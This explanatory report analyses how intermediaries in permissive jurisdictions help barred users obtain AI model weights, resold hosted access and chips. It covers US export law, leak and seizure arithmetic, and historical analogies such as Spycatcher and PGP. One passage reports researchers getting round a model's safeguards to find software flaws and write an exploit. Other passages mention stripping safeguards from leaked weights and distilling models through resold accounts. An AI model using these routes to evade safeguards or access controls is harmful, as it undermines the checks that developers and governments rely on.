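# Evading restrictions on AI model weights through intermediaries in permissive jurisdictions

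## What is restricted, and what an intermediary abroad changes

Governments and AI companies limit who may obtain or use the most capable AI models, and who may buy the chips that train and run them. Someone barred by such a limit can turn to an intermediary, a person or firm that obtains the restricted item or service and passes it on. The intermediary often works from a permissive jurisdiction, which is a country that has no matching restriction, does not enforce the one it has, or protects those who break another country's restriction. How well this works depends a good deal on what the restriction covers, and what US rules cover has changed several times since January 2025.

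### Weights, and access without weights

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever the user enters. Its weights are the numbers that set how heavily each operation counts. Before training, these numbers produce meaningless output. The developer then feeds the model large quantities of data while an algorithm adjusts the weights until the output improves. The values a model learns, including its weights, are called parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

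The design of a model is often public, or a competitor can work it out. The weights are much harder to reproduce, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips and several months. Once the weights exist, though, ordinary computers can store, copy and send them like any other data. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, bases its main argument on this combination of high cost and easy copying. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, which are legal rules that require a government licence before an item goes to certain places, persons or uses.

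The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model keeps them private, or shares them only with chosen hosts, and sells hosted access. The customer sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the developer's or host's servers, and the customer receives only the answer. Software usually sends these requests through an application programming interface (API), a standard channel between programs.

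Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model in private and alter it, including by removing its safeguards against, for example, helping with a biological weapon, and nobody can recall the file. A customer with hosted access has none of this freedom, because the host can log requests, refuse some of them and close the account. In spring 2026, US officials grew worried and considered export controls after Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding security holes in software. According to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026), Anthropic revoked the company's access and the officials held off. Revoking access would not have stopped the company from using the model if it had held a copy of the weights.

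### Export law, terms of service and licences

Export law binds anyone who handles a controlled item, including people who never signed an agreement with its maker, and a violation can lead to fines or prison. Terms of service are a contract between a developer and an account holder. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, list the countries in which they offer their models and forbid customers to use the models' answers to build competing models. A developer that discovers a breach can close the account and perhaps sue, but it can do little about a person abroad who never opened an account and buys answers from someone who did. A model licence accompanies downloadable weights, and some licences exclude whole countries. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, although nothing in the files prevents the models from running there.

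The same act can violate one set of rules without violating the others. BIS deliberately placed no new restriction on API access in the Diffusion Rule, reasoning that the world could benefit from American models as long as the weights stayed in secure locations. Under that rule, a company that reached a closed model through an account in a third country might have violated the developer's terms but not the export rule. The difference affects how serious a reported evasion is and whether a federal agency or the developer's fraud team is responsible for stopping it.

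### How US export law takes hold

The American rules matter most because American firms develop the leading closed models and American technology goes into nearly all the chips used to train them. These rules are in the Export Administration Regulations and can apply to a transaction at four points.

Whether a US export needs a licence depends partly on the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, each with a code, and the most advanced AI chips fall under category 3A090. The destination also matters. Even before the latest changes, exporters needed a licence to ship those chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The strictest rules apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Controls can also apply to a person, such as a blacklisted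 company, or to an end use. An otherwise uncontrolled shipment may need a licence if the exporter knows it will serve a foreign military intelligence agency.

US export controls still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. A re-export, which is a shipment from one foreign country to another, can need a US licence, and so can a transfer between two parties inside one foreign country. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on US soil is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's country.

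An intermediary can get around a control based only on destination without lying. For example, a Shanghai firm that wants chips requiring a licence for China can set up a subsidiary in a country for which no licence is needed and have the subsidiary order them. BIS wrote in January 2025 that credible public reporting had identified Chinese companies doing this through subsidiaries in a range of "uncontrolled destinations". The remedy is the ultimate-parent test, which classifies a firm by where its ultimate owner is headquartered. The test has applied worldwide for advanced chips since November 2023. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes how BIS restated it on 31 May 2026, after the agency's suspension of other rules had evidently left some exporters unsure.

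The test closes the legal gap, but enforcing it depends on ownership information that the seller may be unable to find. An order form includes a shipping address but usually doesn't identify who owns the buyer's parent company. If a nominally independent trading company buys on behalf of the Shanghai firm, it has no Chinese parent to find.

The foreign direct product rule also extends US control to goods that are made abroad and never enter the United States. It covers items that are the direct product of controlled US technology or software, and items made in a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The US can therefore require a licence for a processor that a Taiwanese factory makes and a Malaysian firm buys.

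The regulations generally stop covering software or technology once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread. BIS applied the same principle to model weights. An American developer may therefore publish an open-weight model to the entire world, including to countries that could never get a licence for a closed model of the same quality. Anyone who wants the published model can get it without an intermediary.

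### Category 4E091

Before 2025, no US export control specifically covered model weights. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, created category 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. The total included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and cleaning data. BIS used computation as a proxy for capability because research had shown that the two rise together, and it left open the possibility of adopting a better measure later.

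Exporting such weights to any destination required a licence. BIS would presume approval for 18 allied destinations, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and presume denial everywhere else. Companies headquartered in an allied destination often did not need a licence, even for their offices elsewhere, if they met security conditions and the offices were not in Macau or a D:5 country. A subsidiary in Paris whose ultimate parent was headquartered in a non-allied country did not qualify for this exemption.

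BIS drafted many of the provisions with intermediaries in mind. A new foreign direct product rule covered weights that a foreign developer trained abroad on controlled chips, and the developer could not escape it by doing some extra training on other hardware afterwards. BIS also added a warning sign for firms that rent out computing power. An American cloud company might train a model for the US subsidiary of a foreign group and hand over the weights inside the United States. Nothing has crossed a border at that point, but the subsidiary can immediately send the file to its parent. The cloud company was to ask whether the customer planned to export the model, and it risked liability for aiding a violation if it did not.

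The exemption for published weights also let developers train a published model further without falling under the control, up to 2×10^25 operations or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best open-weight model, whichever was higher. Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model were exempt too, because BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert one when a better model was free. That reasoning is sensible, but the exemption made the scope of the American control depend on what developers in other countries released. Each stronger open-weight release, whether from Hangzhou, Paris or California, would have exempted more closed American models.

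None of it had practical effect. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and on 13 May, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* recounts, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. The formal rescission came eighteen months later. In July 2026 an analysis in the National Law Review pointed out that the text of 4E091 was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and that Commerce could have revived it without notice. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had concluded in May 2026 that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the administration should have submitted to Congress.

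BIS finally removed the category, together with the foreign direct product rule for weights, in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rest of that rule concerns chips and the data centres that rent them out. US export law now has no category written for model weights, though a condition on some chip sales still covers them. When Commerce began considering sales of H200-class chips to China case by case in January 2026, it required cloud firms receiving the chips to promise not to transfer weights trained on them.

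### The letters of June 2026

The only US export control that has kept people from using a particular model came in a private letter. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of this, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access either model.

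BIS used an "is-informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence for exports it could otherwise make freely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that, unlike licence decisions, such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). The letter also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

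Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer, including Americans. It did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address gives a rough location and a payment card gives a billing country, but neither shows a user's nationality.

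Even a perfect check at the login page would not have stopped all foreign access, because many customers build a model into their own products and internal tools. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the problem this created for companies using the models. If an American firm's software passed requests to Fable on behalf of an engineer in Toronto, or a Canadian engineer in Boston, the firm was giving a foreign person access. Under the letter, an ordinary business customer could become an intermediary without choosing to.

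The letter's legality is disputed. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an article carried by Mondaq, identified two legal grounds in it: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and the rule on items that might reach foreign military intelligence. Both grounds are an awkward fit for the letter. The military-intelligence rule lists particular countries, including China and Russia, whereas the letter covered foreign persons from every country. The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, although BIS had said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software on someone else's server is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes similar BIS guidance on renting out computing capacity. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security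 Act, would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

The government's reading has some merit. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that the most serious risks from advanced AI come more from use than from possession. If a model can give a foreign intelligence service a working attack on a power grid, it matters little to the victim that the weights never left the United States. The law can also regulate the transfer of knowledge as well as the shipment of objects, as it already does with deemed exports. But these points mainly support a view of what the law ought to cover. BIS's own opinions weigh against the government's reading of the law as it stood in June 2026, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to annul the letter, arguing that it exceeded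 the government's authority. Commerce lifted the controls without resolving that question, and WilmerHale still found BIS's authority over remote access unclear in November.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that the factual case for the restriction was also weaker than the reaction implied. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, though, the letter restricted a capability that barred users could already get from China without breaking any American rule. Export lawyers call this problem foreign availability, meaning that an equivalent product is available from a supplier outside the restricting country's reach.

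On 26 June a second letter dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

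Commerce ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic said on 1 July that access to both had been restored. However, S&P Global called the reversal partial, and the National Law Review wrote later in July that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US institutions. These accounts are compatible because Mythos 5 had never been on general sale. Access was restored only for a set of US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed adding more partners at home and abroad. The remaining limit seems to have rested on an understanding between Anthropic and the government rather than a licensing rule.

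Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and public bodies in countries allied with the United States lost access to the models without warning and without any contractual remedy. Because hosted access can end in an evening, even for users in allied countries, people who are not under any sanction have a reason to want weights they can keep, or a supplier in another country.

### Three senses of a permissive jurisdiction

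Countries can be permissive for quite different reasons, and the reason affects what a restricting government can do about it.

Some countries have no matching restriction. In mid-June 2026, while Fable 5 was unavailable, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights under a licence that allows almost any use. US government evaluators judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. China did not stop the release, and people who downloaded the weights were not evading any restriction. When there is no such law, the restricting country can ask the other country to legislate, or it can extend its own law abroad, as the foreign direct product rule does.

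Other jurisdictions have a rule but do not enforce it. For AI weights, the best-documented example is the United States itself, which had 4E091 in its regulations from January 2025 to November 2026 but never applied it. American officials are usually concerned about lax enforcement in other countries. The November 2026 rule names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, the movement of a lawfully exported item to a buyer or use that the licence or the law did not permit. Commerce also intends to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or blacklisting, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. A high risk of diversion does not prove that a government tolerates evasion. Malaysia's trade minister, for example, announced that same month that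 data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

A few jurisdictions go further and shield people who break a foreign rule. The European Union's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies from complying with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and bars courts in the Union from enforcing judgments based on them. In January 2021, China's commerce ministry adopted rules with a similar purpose that are not tied to a fixed list of foreign laws. The European statute has nothing to do with AI, but it shows how a blocking law can change an intermediary's position. A firm in a country that merely has no rule can still choose to follow the American one, whereas a blocking law may make that choice an offence.

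An intermediary in any of these places can help a barred user in four main ways. It can pass on a copy of the weights, whether stolen, leaked or lawfully obtained. It can resell access to a hosted model through its own accounts. It can collect a restricted model's answers so that someone else can train a rival model on them, a technique called distillation. Or it can help the user do without the restricted model, by shipping chips onward or renting out computing power from a data centre in a third country.

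## Why files, accounts and chips escape at different rates

Someone who passes on model weights has to succeed only once. A reseller of hosted access has to keep opening accounts as the host closes them, and a chip smuggler has to get each shipment through. Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters, using illustrative round numbers rather than estimates: a 1% yearly chance of a leak, 1,000 new accounts a day and 20% of shipments seized.

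### Files

Suppose n organisations hold a copy of a closed model's weights, and each has the same chance p of leaking it in any year, whatever happens to the others. One holder keeps the file safe for a year with probability 1 − p. All of them keep it safe for t years with probability (1 − p)^(nt), so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

If each holder of the weights has a 1% chance of a leak per year, 20 holders have about a 45% chance of at least one leak over three years. With 200 holders, the chance is about 87% in a single year. The chance reaches 50% after nearly three and a half years with 20 holders, and after about four months with 200. An intermediary abroad is often an additional holder, such as a cloud company that hosts the model for customers in its region.

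Real holders differ in how likely they are to leak. Suppose 19 careful holders each have a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year and one careless holder has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 21.5%. Making the careful holders perfect would lower it only to 20%, while bringing the careless one up to their standard would lower it to 2%. The group's average security is therefore a poor guide to the risk, and a developer should usually focus on the least secure holder.

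Holders are also not independent of each other. They may run the same server software or employ the same contractor, so one flaw can expose many of them at once. For a given p, the chance of at least one leak is therefore lower than the formula suggests. If 20 holders always failed together or not at all, the yearly chance would be 1% instead of 18%. But a flaw that exposes 20 holders is also worth more to a thief, which probably raises p for all of them.

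There is little evidence on what p is for model weights. The nearest comparison may be *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which modelled the exposure of a conspiracy as a random event that any member could cause, and estimated the yearly chance per person from three scandals. The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme (up to 30,000 people, six years) and the Tuskegee syphilis study (6,700 people, 25 years) each gave about 4 in a million. A scandal over forensic evidence at the FBI (500 people, six years) gave 245 in a million. At the FBI rate, an organisation where about 40 people can copy the weights has a 1% chance of a leak each year. At the PRISM rate, about 2,500 people would need to have that access for the chance to be the same. Neither figure includes theft by outsiders.

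Grimes's equation also differs from the one above. He used the probability that somebody leaks within a year as the average number of leaks per year. A probability can't exceed one, so his model gives at most a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, however many people know the secret. For the two illustrations above, it gives 42% instead of 45% and 58% instead of 87%. The two equations nearly agree when a leak in any single year is unlikely, but his understates the risk for a file with hundreds of holders.

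In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) objects that Grimes used only conspiracies that came to light, which inflates his estimates of p, and counted whole institutions instead of the people in a position to reveal the secret, which lowers them. Nobody knows which error is larger. Hagen adds that a leak often fails to convince anyone, but this matters less for weights, since whoever receives the file can test it by running it.

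Another problem is that the 2016 paper shows the total chance of exposure falling over time for conspiracies whose members die off. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that this is impossible, because a secret can't become unexposed. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used a corrected version that adds up the risk over time. The same correction applies to weights, because a developer that cuts its hosts from 200 to 20 lowers the risk from then on but does nothing about a copy that has already escaped.

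### Accounts

Resellers of hosted access need a stock of working accounts. Once they are opening accounts at a steady rate and losing them equally fast, the number in use equals the number opened per day times the average lifetime in days. If resellers open 1,000 accounts a day and each lasts 20 days, they have 20,000 in use. If the host's fraud team cuts the lifetime to ten days, the stock falls to 10,000 unless the resellers open 2,000 a day.

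When accounts last half as long, a reseller must open twice as many, which doubles the setup cost per day of use. If an account costs $5 to set up, each day of use costs 25 cents at a 20-day lifetime and 50 cents at ten days. The reseller has to absorb the difference or charge customers more. This calculation treats all accounts as equal, but some carry more traffic than others. A host that finds the busiest accounts first can remove most of the traffic while closing few accounts.

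If the host could block every new account at sign-up, the stock of existing accounts would run down within weeks. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) note in *Self-Destructing Models* that a host that can't do this must monitor usage to know whom to cut off. Closing an account doesn't recover the answers the customer has already collected, so distillation is harder to undo than ordinary resale.

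### Chips

The economics of seizure come largely from research on illegal drugs. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) restates and updates the argument of "Risks and Prices", a 1986 essay by Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman. Dealers aim to make money, so enforcement works much like a tax. Dealers pass the cost of seized goods on to users and also charge them for the risks of dealing.

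If officials seize a share s of shipments, the smuggler has to send 1/(1 − s) units for each one that arrives, and the cost per delivered unit rises by the same factor. In Caulkins and Reuter's example, officials seize a third of drugs and traffickers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume. If officials seize 20% of smuggled chips, the cost per delivered chip rises by 25%, and if they seize 50%, it doubles. These cost increases hold only if the smuggler loses the full cost of each seized chip, can buy another at the same price and faces no other penalty.

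A seizure rate that barely affects the cocaine trade could hurt a chip smuggler badly. A gram of cocaine that sells for over $100 in Chicago costs about $1 when it leaves Colombia, so if a fifth is seized, replacing it adds about 25 cents to the cost of each gram delivered. An advanced chip is already expensive when the smuggler buys it, and the same loss rate adds a quarter of that purchase price to the cost of each chip delivered.

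The formula leaves out penalties, which can cost more than seizures. Caulkins and Reuter estimated that seized drugs and assets accounted for 8–11% of the retail price of cocaine in 1990, and compensation for the risk of prison for 24%. A broker who could go to prison for diverting chips will presumably also want payment for that risk. In a permissive jurisdiction that doesn't prosecute, the broker has little such risk to charge for, even if officials elsewhere seize some of the chips.

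Harsher enforcement does not reliably raise prices further, though. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that a US cocaine seller plausibly faced more than five times the risk of prison in 2005 as in 1985, yet the price had fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (Pollack and Reuter, 2014) concludes that prohibition itself raises prices far above those of a legal market, but finds little evidence that tougher enforcement adds to the effect. If chips followed this pattern, moderate enforcement would bring most of the benefit. They may not, because only a few companies make advanced chips, whereas many farmers can replace a lost coca crop.

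### One lenient country

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983), an economics paper, compares public goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts with goods that depend only on the smallest effort (the weakest link) or only on the largest (the best shot). A city wall that attackers can cross at its lowest point is a weakest-link good. The secrecy of a file that several countries hold is roughly a weakest-link good too, because it depends on the least careful country.

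In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian models a system whose security depends on the party that makes the least effort. Each party weighs its benefit from a secure system against the cost of its own effort, and the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost does the least. The others have no reason to do more, since their extra effort wouldn't make the system more secure. When the parties differ, adding more of them tends to make the system less reliable, because a newcomer may be the weakest yet. A government that lets allies host a closed model therefore has to consider how well the least committed ally will protect it.

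Hirshleifer was more hopeful, concluding that free riding is a smaller problem with weakest-link goods than with ordinary public goods, because no party can count on the others to make up for its shortfall. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this in experiments. But the reasoning applies only when every party wants the good. A country that profits from resellers, or wants the model for its own companies, gains from weak enforcement and may make no effort at all. The other countries then have to pay it, pressure it or keep the file off its territory.

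A country can be a weak link without being hostile. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) finds that many states are unclear about how to apply export controls to AI models at the national level.

A lenient country does less damage to controls on smuggled goods than to controls on files, where one open route would make guarding the others almost useless. *Sealing the Borders* (Reuter, Crawford and Cave, 1988), a RAND Corporation study, simulated cocaine smugglers who could choose among eleven routes and moved towards the safer ones. Raising the chance of interception from 20% to 50% on five routes increased total smuggling costs by 38%. Raising it on ten routes increased them by 70%, even though one easier route remained. Even then, the cost of getting cocaine to the final user rose by less than 10%, because smuggling was a small part of the retail price.

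Accounts fall between files and chips. A reseller can move its sign-ups to a country with lax checks, but its traffic still reaches the host's servers, and the host can close an account no matter where its owner opened it.

### Four measures of success

Four measures follow from these models. *Delay* is how much longer a barred user waits for the item. *Added cost* is what evasion costs on top of the normal price. *Quantity denied* is how much less barred users obtain than they would have without the restriction. The last measure is *whether access can be revoked* after it has begun. The table applies these measures to each item, using the illustrative numbers.

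| | File | Accounts | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Even odds of a leak after nearly 3.5 years with 20 holders, or 4 months with 200 | Days or weeks, while the reseller replaces closed accounts | The time needed to find another supplier or route |
| Added cost | Close to zero per copy after the first leak | Set-up cost per day of use doubles if the lifetime halves | 25% if officials seize 20% |
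| Quantity denied | Everything before a leak, very little after | Half the stock if the lifetime halves and openings stay the same | Depends on whether the smuggler can buy replacements |
| Can access be revoked? | No | Yes, if the host can identify the account | Rarely, once the chip has arrived |

Officials often report seizures, but these are a poor measure of quantity denied. Suppose barred buyers want 100 chips and officials seize 20% of the chips shipped. A smuggler with unlimited supply sends 125, loses 25 and delivers all 100, so the quantity denied is zero. A smuggler who can obtain only 100 loses 20 and delivers 80, so the quantity denied is 20 even though officials seized fewer chips. Similarly, the RAND study reports that US cocaine seizures rose from under 2 tonnes in 1981 to over 25 tonnes in 1985, while estimated imports rose by 150% and the import price fell sharply.

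Counts of closed accounts can mislead in the same way. If accounts last half as long and resellers open them twice as fast, the host closes 2,000 accounts a day instead of 1,000, but the resellers still have 20,000 in use.

### The comparison with pirated software

A common objection to controls on AI models is that people will copy models as easily as they copy films and computer games. One source is Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Flynn noted that piracy is widespread even when companies sell expensive software and have strong reasons to prevent copying, and argued that controls on general-purpose AI software would be even less effective because its makers mostly published it and wanted it to spread.

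Henderson and colleagues present this as an argument about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. But Flynn was writing mainly about software libraries and untrained algorithms, which contain no learned weights. He thought developers of trained systems for specific applications would want to prevent copying, and that existing controls on those systems were appropriate, though still difficult to enforce. His argument therefore doesn't show that controls on closed weights must fail.

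Software is easy to pirate because every customer receives a complete working copy, another copy costs almost nothing, and an ordinary computer can run it. Chips can't be copied this way, so a smuggler has to buy each one. Flynn considered the machines that make chips even easier to control, because they are huge, rare and hard to replicate. One company made the most advanced photolithography machines, only a few dozen a year, at $116 million each. Customers with hosted access can't copy the program either, because they receive only its answers. Sharing that access is more like sharing a password for a streaming service, which the company can cancel.

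Closed model weights are only partly comparable to pirated software. They are as easy to copy as any other file, but a popular program has millions of holders, while a closed model may have only a handful. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of leaking the file in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five holders and nearly 100% with a million. A developer that gives copies to many vetted users therefore raises its risk of a leak, as happened to Meta with its Llama model in 2023.

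The need for hardware also limits how useful a leak is. Henderson and colleagues describe a project that ran Llama models with several billion parameters on a laptop by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, far more than a laptop's memory. Anyone who obtains the file still needs to own or rent a room of servers to run it, so chip controls can limit the damage when the largest models leak.

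Published weights fit the comparison best because their developer wants people to copy them, and an equally capable open model makes restricting a closed one less effective.

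## Books, code and gun designs published beyond a ban

Governments, courts and companies have often tried to suppress material that someone then published from another country. The best-documented cases include a spy's memoirs, an encryption program, the design of a plastic pistol and a library of scientific papers. The length of the delay each ban caused depended largely on how much effort readers would make. People willing to order a book from abroad or search for a file could often get the material years before it appeared in newspapers, shops or ordinary software.

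### *Spycatcher*

Peter Wright worked for MI5, Britain's domestic security service, from 1955 to 1976, and later wrote a memoir, *Spycatcher*, without its permission. The book alleged, among other things, that MI5 had burgled and bugged embassies and tried to undermine the Labour government of the 1970s. Wright was living in Australia, so the British Attorney General sued there in September 1985, and Wright and his publisher promised not to publish before the hearing. In June 1986 the Observer and the Guardian reported some of the allegations. The Attorney General then obtained injunctions in England that stopped both papers from publishing any more material from Wright, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991).

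None of this bound an American publisher. Viking Penguin bought the US rights from Wright's Australian publisher and published the book on 14 July 1987. The British government did not sue, because its lawyers had advised that it would lose. Britons bought copies on holiday or ordered them from American bookshops, whose telephone numbers were widely advertised in Britain. The government had the power to ban imports but thought a ban "likely to be ineffective", and tried only to keep the book out of British bookshops and public libraries. By October, American readers had bought nearly all of the roughly 715,000 copies printed in the United States.

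The English courts kept the injunctions against the newspapers in place for another 15 months. The Court of Appeal held that papers outside the original lawsuit could also be in contempt if they published the material, which in effect extended the injunctions to all British media. On 30 July 1987 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, voted three to two to keep the injunctions until trial. Lord Brandon accepted that most of the damage had been done but thought the courts could still discourage other officers from following Wright's example. Lord Bridge, who had recently chaired the government's Security Commission, dissented. He thought it was too late to protect any secret, and that keeping freely available information from the British public was a step towards totalitarian censorship.

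The Attorney General also lost in Australia, in a New South Wales appeal court in September 1987 and in the High Court in June 1988. The High Court held that Australian courts do not enforce another government's interest in its security service. The Attorney General failed to get an injunction in New Zealand and won one in Hong Kong, but it was of little use because the book was on sale in Sydney, Dublin and New York.

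On 13 October 1988 the Lords refused to make the Spycatcher injunctions permanent. The Attorney General told the House of Commons that the only reason was the book's wide publication abroad (Hansard, 1988). The Sunday Times still had to give up its profits from an extract it had printed two days before the American edition, so English courts could punish an intermediary in London even though they could not reach the one in New York. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that the injunctions had violated freedom of expression after July 1987. By 14 votes to ten, it accepted the injunctions for the year before that, when the book was still an unpublished manuscript.

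Counting from the promise in the Australian court, a British reader waited 22 months if they ordered the book from America on the day it appeared, or 37 months if they relied on the newspapers. These delays overstate how much the ban concealed, because earlier books by the journalist Chapman Pincher and a 1984 television interview with Wright had already revealed some of the material.

### PGP

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") in 1991 as a free program for encrypting email and files. Encryption software was then on the US Munitions List, so the State Department controlled its export as it did that of weapons, according to the National Academies. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and the Customs Service opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann. It lasted three years, and he faced a possible prison sentence and a million-dollar fine,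 according to The Bitcoin Annotated. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

By then Zimmermann had found a form of the program that the government was reluctant to restrict, a printed book. The State Department had cleared for export a textbook, *Applied Cryptography*, which included printed source code, the human-readable instructions from which a computer builds a program. But when the engineer Phil Karn asked to export code on a floppy disk, the department refused, according to the book extracts in *Zimmermann PGP*. Zimmermann arranged for MIT Press to print the PGP source code as a book and applied for the same clearance. He expected the government to find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library.

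Booksellers did not wait for the government's answer. Hortmann (1995), in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, wrote from the University of Bremen that international distributors seemed to be ignoring the foreword's warning that the book might not be exportable. His post was about rebuilding the program from scanned pages. Activists did the same with PGP 5.0 in 1997, taking 12 volumes with 6,000 pages of code to Norway, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. The books came out in mid-June. Antonomasia (1997), in *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, reported that people in Europe had turned them back into electronic source code by 13 August, so the restriction on electronic copies had delayed the code's spread by two months at most.

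The delay was even shorter for people who only wanted to encrypt their email, because unauthorised copies of PGP had been circulating abroad since 1991. The book mainly gave foreigners a legal copy. Hortmann mentioned how awkward it had been to produce legal versions outside the United States, and a bank or an employer would presumably care more about legality than a hobbyist would.

The government also faced a lawsuit, filed in 1995 by Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption method and its source code without a licence. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication. An appeal panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but the full appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the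 rehearing, so the panel's decision never became binding precedent. Pressure also came from the Senate, where a committee had approved a bill to loosen the controls, though it went no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

The new rules, published on 14 January 2000, let companies export most encryption products after a government review but required them to report their sales afterwards. The government kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern", according to the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) from the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called.

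The export rules had a much larger effect on people who never looked for encryption software. For most of the 1990s, American companies sold foreigners web browsers with deliberately weakened encryption, and many users did not know that theirs was weaker. Strong encryption became standard in exported American software more than eight years after PGP had become available to anyone abroad who wanted it.

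### Encryption products from other countries

Foreigners could also buy encryption products developed outside the United States. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, found 805 such products from 35 countries, up from 656 products and 29 countries in December 1997. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the products used strong algorithms, and 512 foreign companies in at least 67 countries made or distributed encryption. The researchers judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average.

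Some foreign firms built their business on selling stronger encryption than American companies could export. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a product that gave 128-bit encryption to browsers whose export versions allowed only 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so guessing a key took 2^88 times as much work. Brokat, a German company, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. A US presidential advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat had taken half of the European internet banking market, and that encryption by then made up 10% or less of its revenue. The export rule had therefore helped to create a competitor in banking software generally.

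The survey had some weaknesses. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of it, and two of its five authors worked for a company that by then owned PGP. They found products through internet searches and appeals on mailing lists, and counted what was available without measuring how many people used it. An earlier study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency had found that American software still dominated world markets in 1996, and that customers often could not tell how strong a product was. Hoffman and colleagues identified a fifth of the 805 products as strong.

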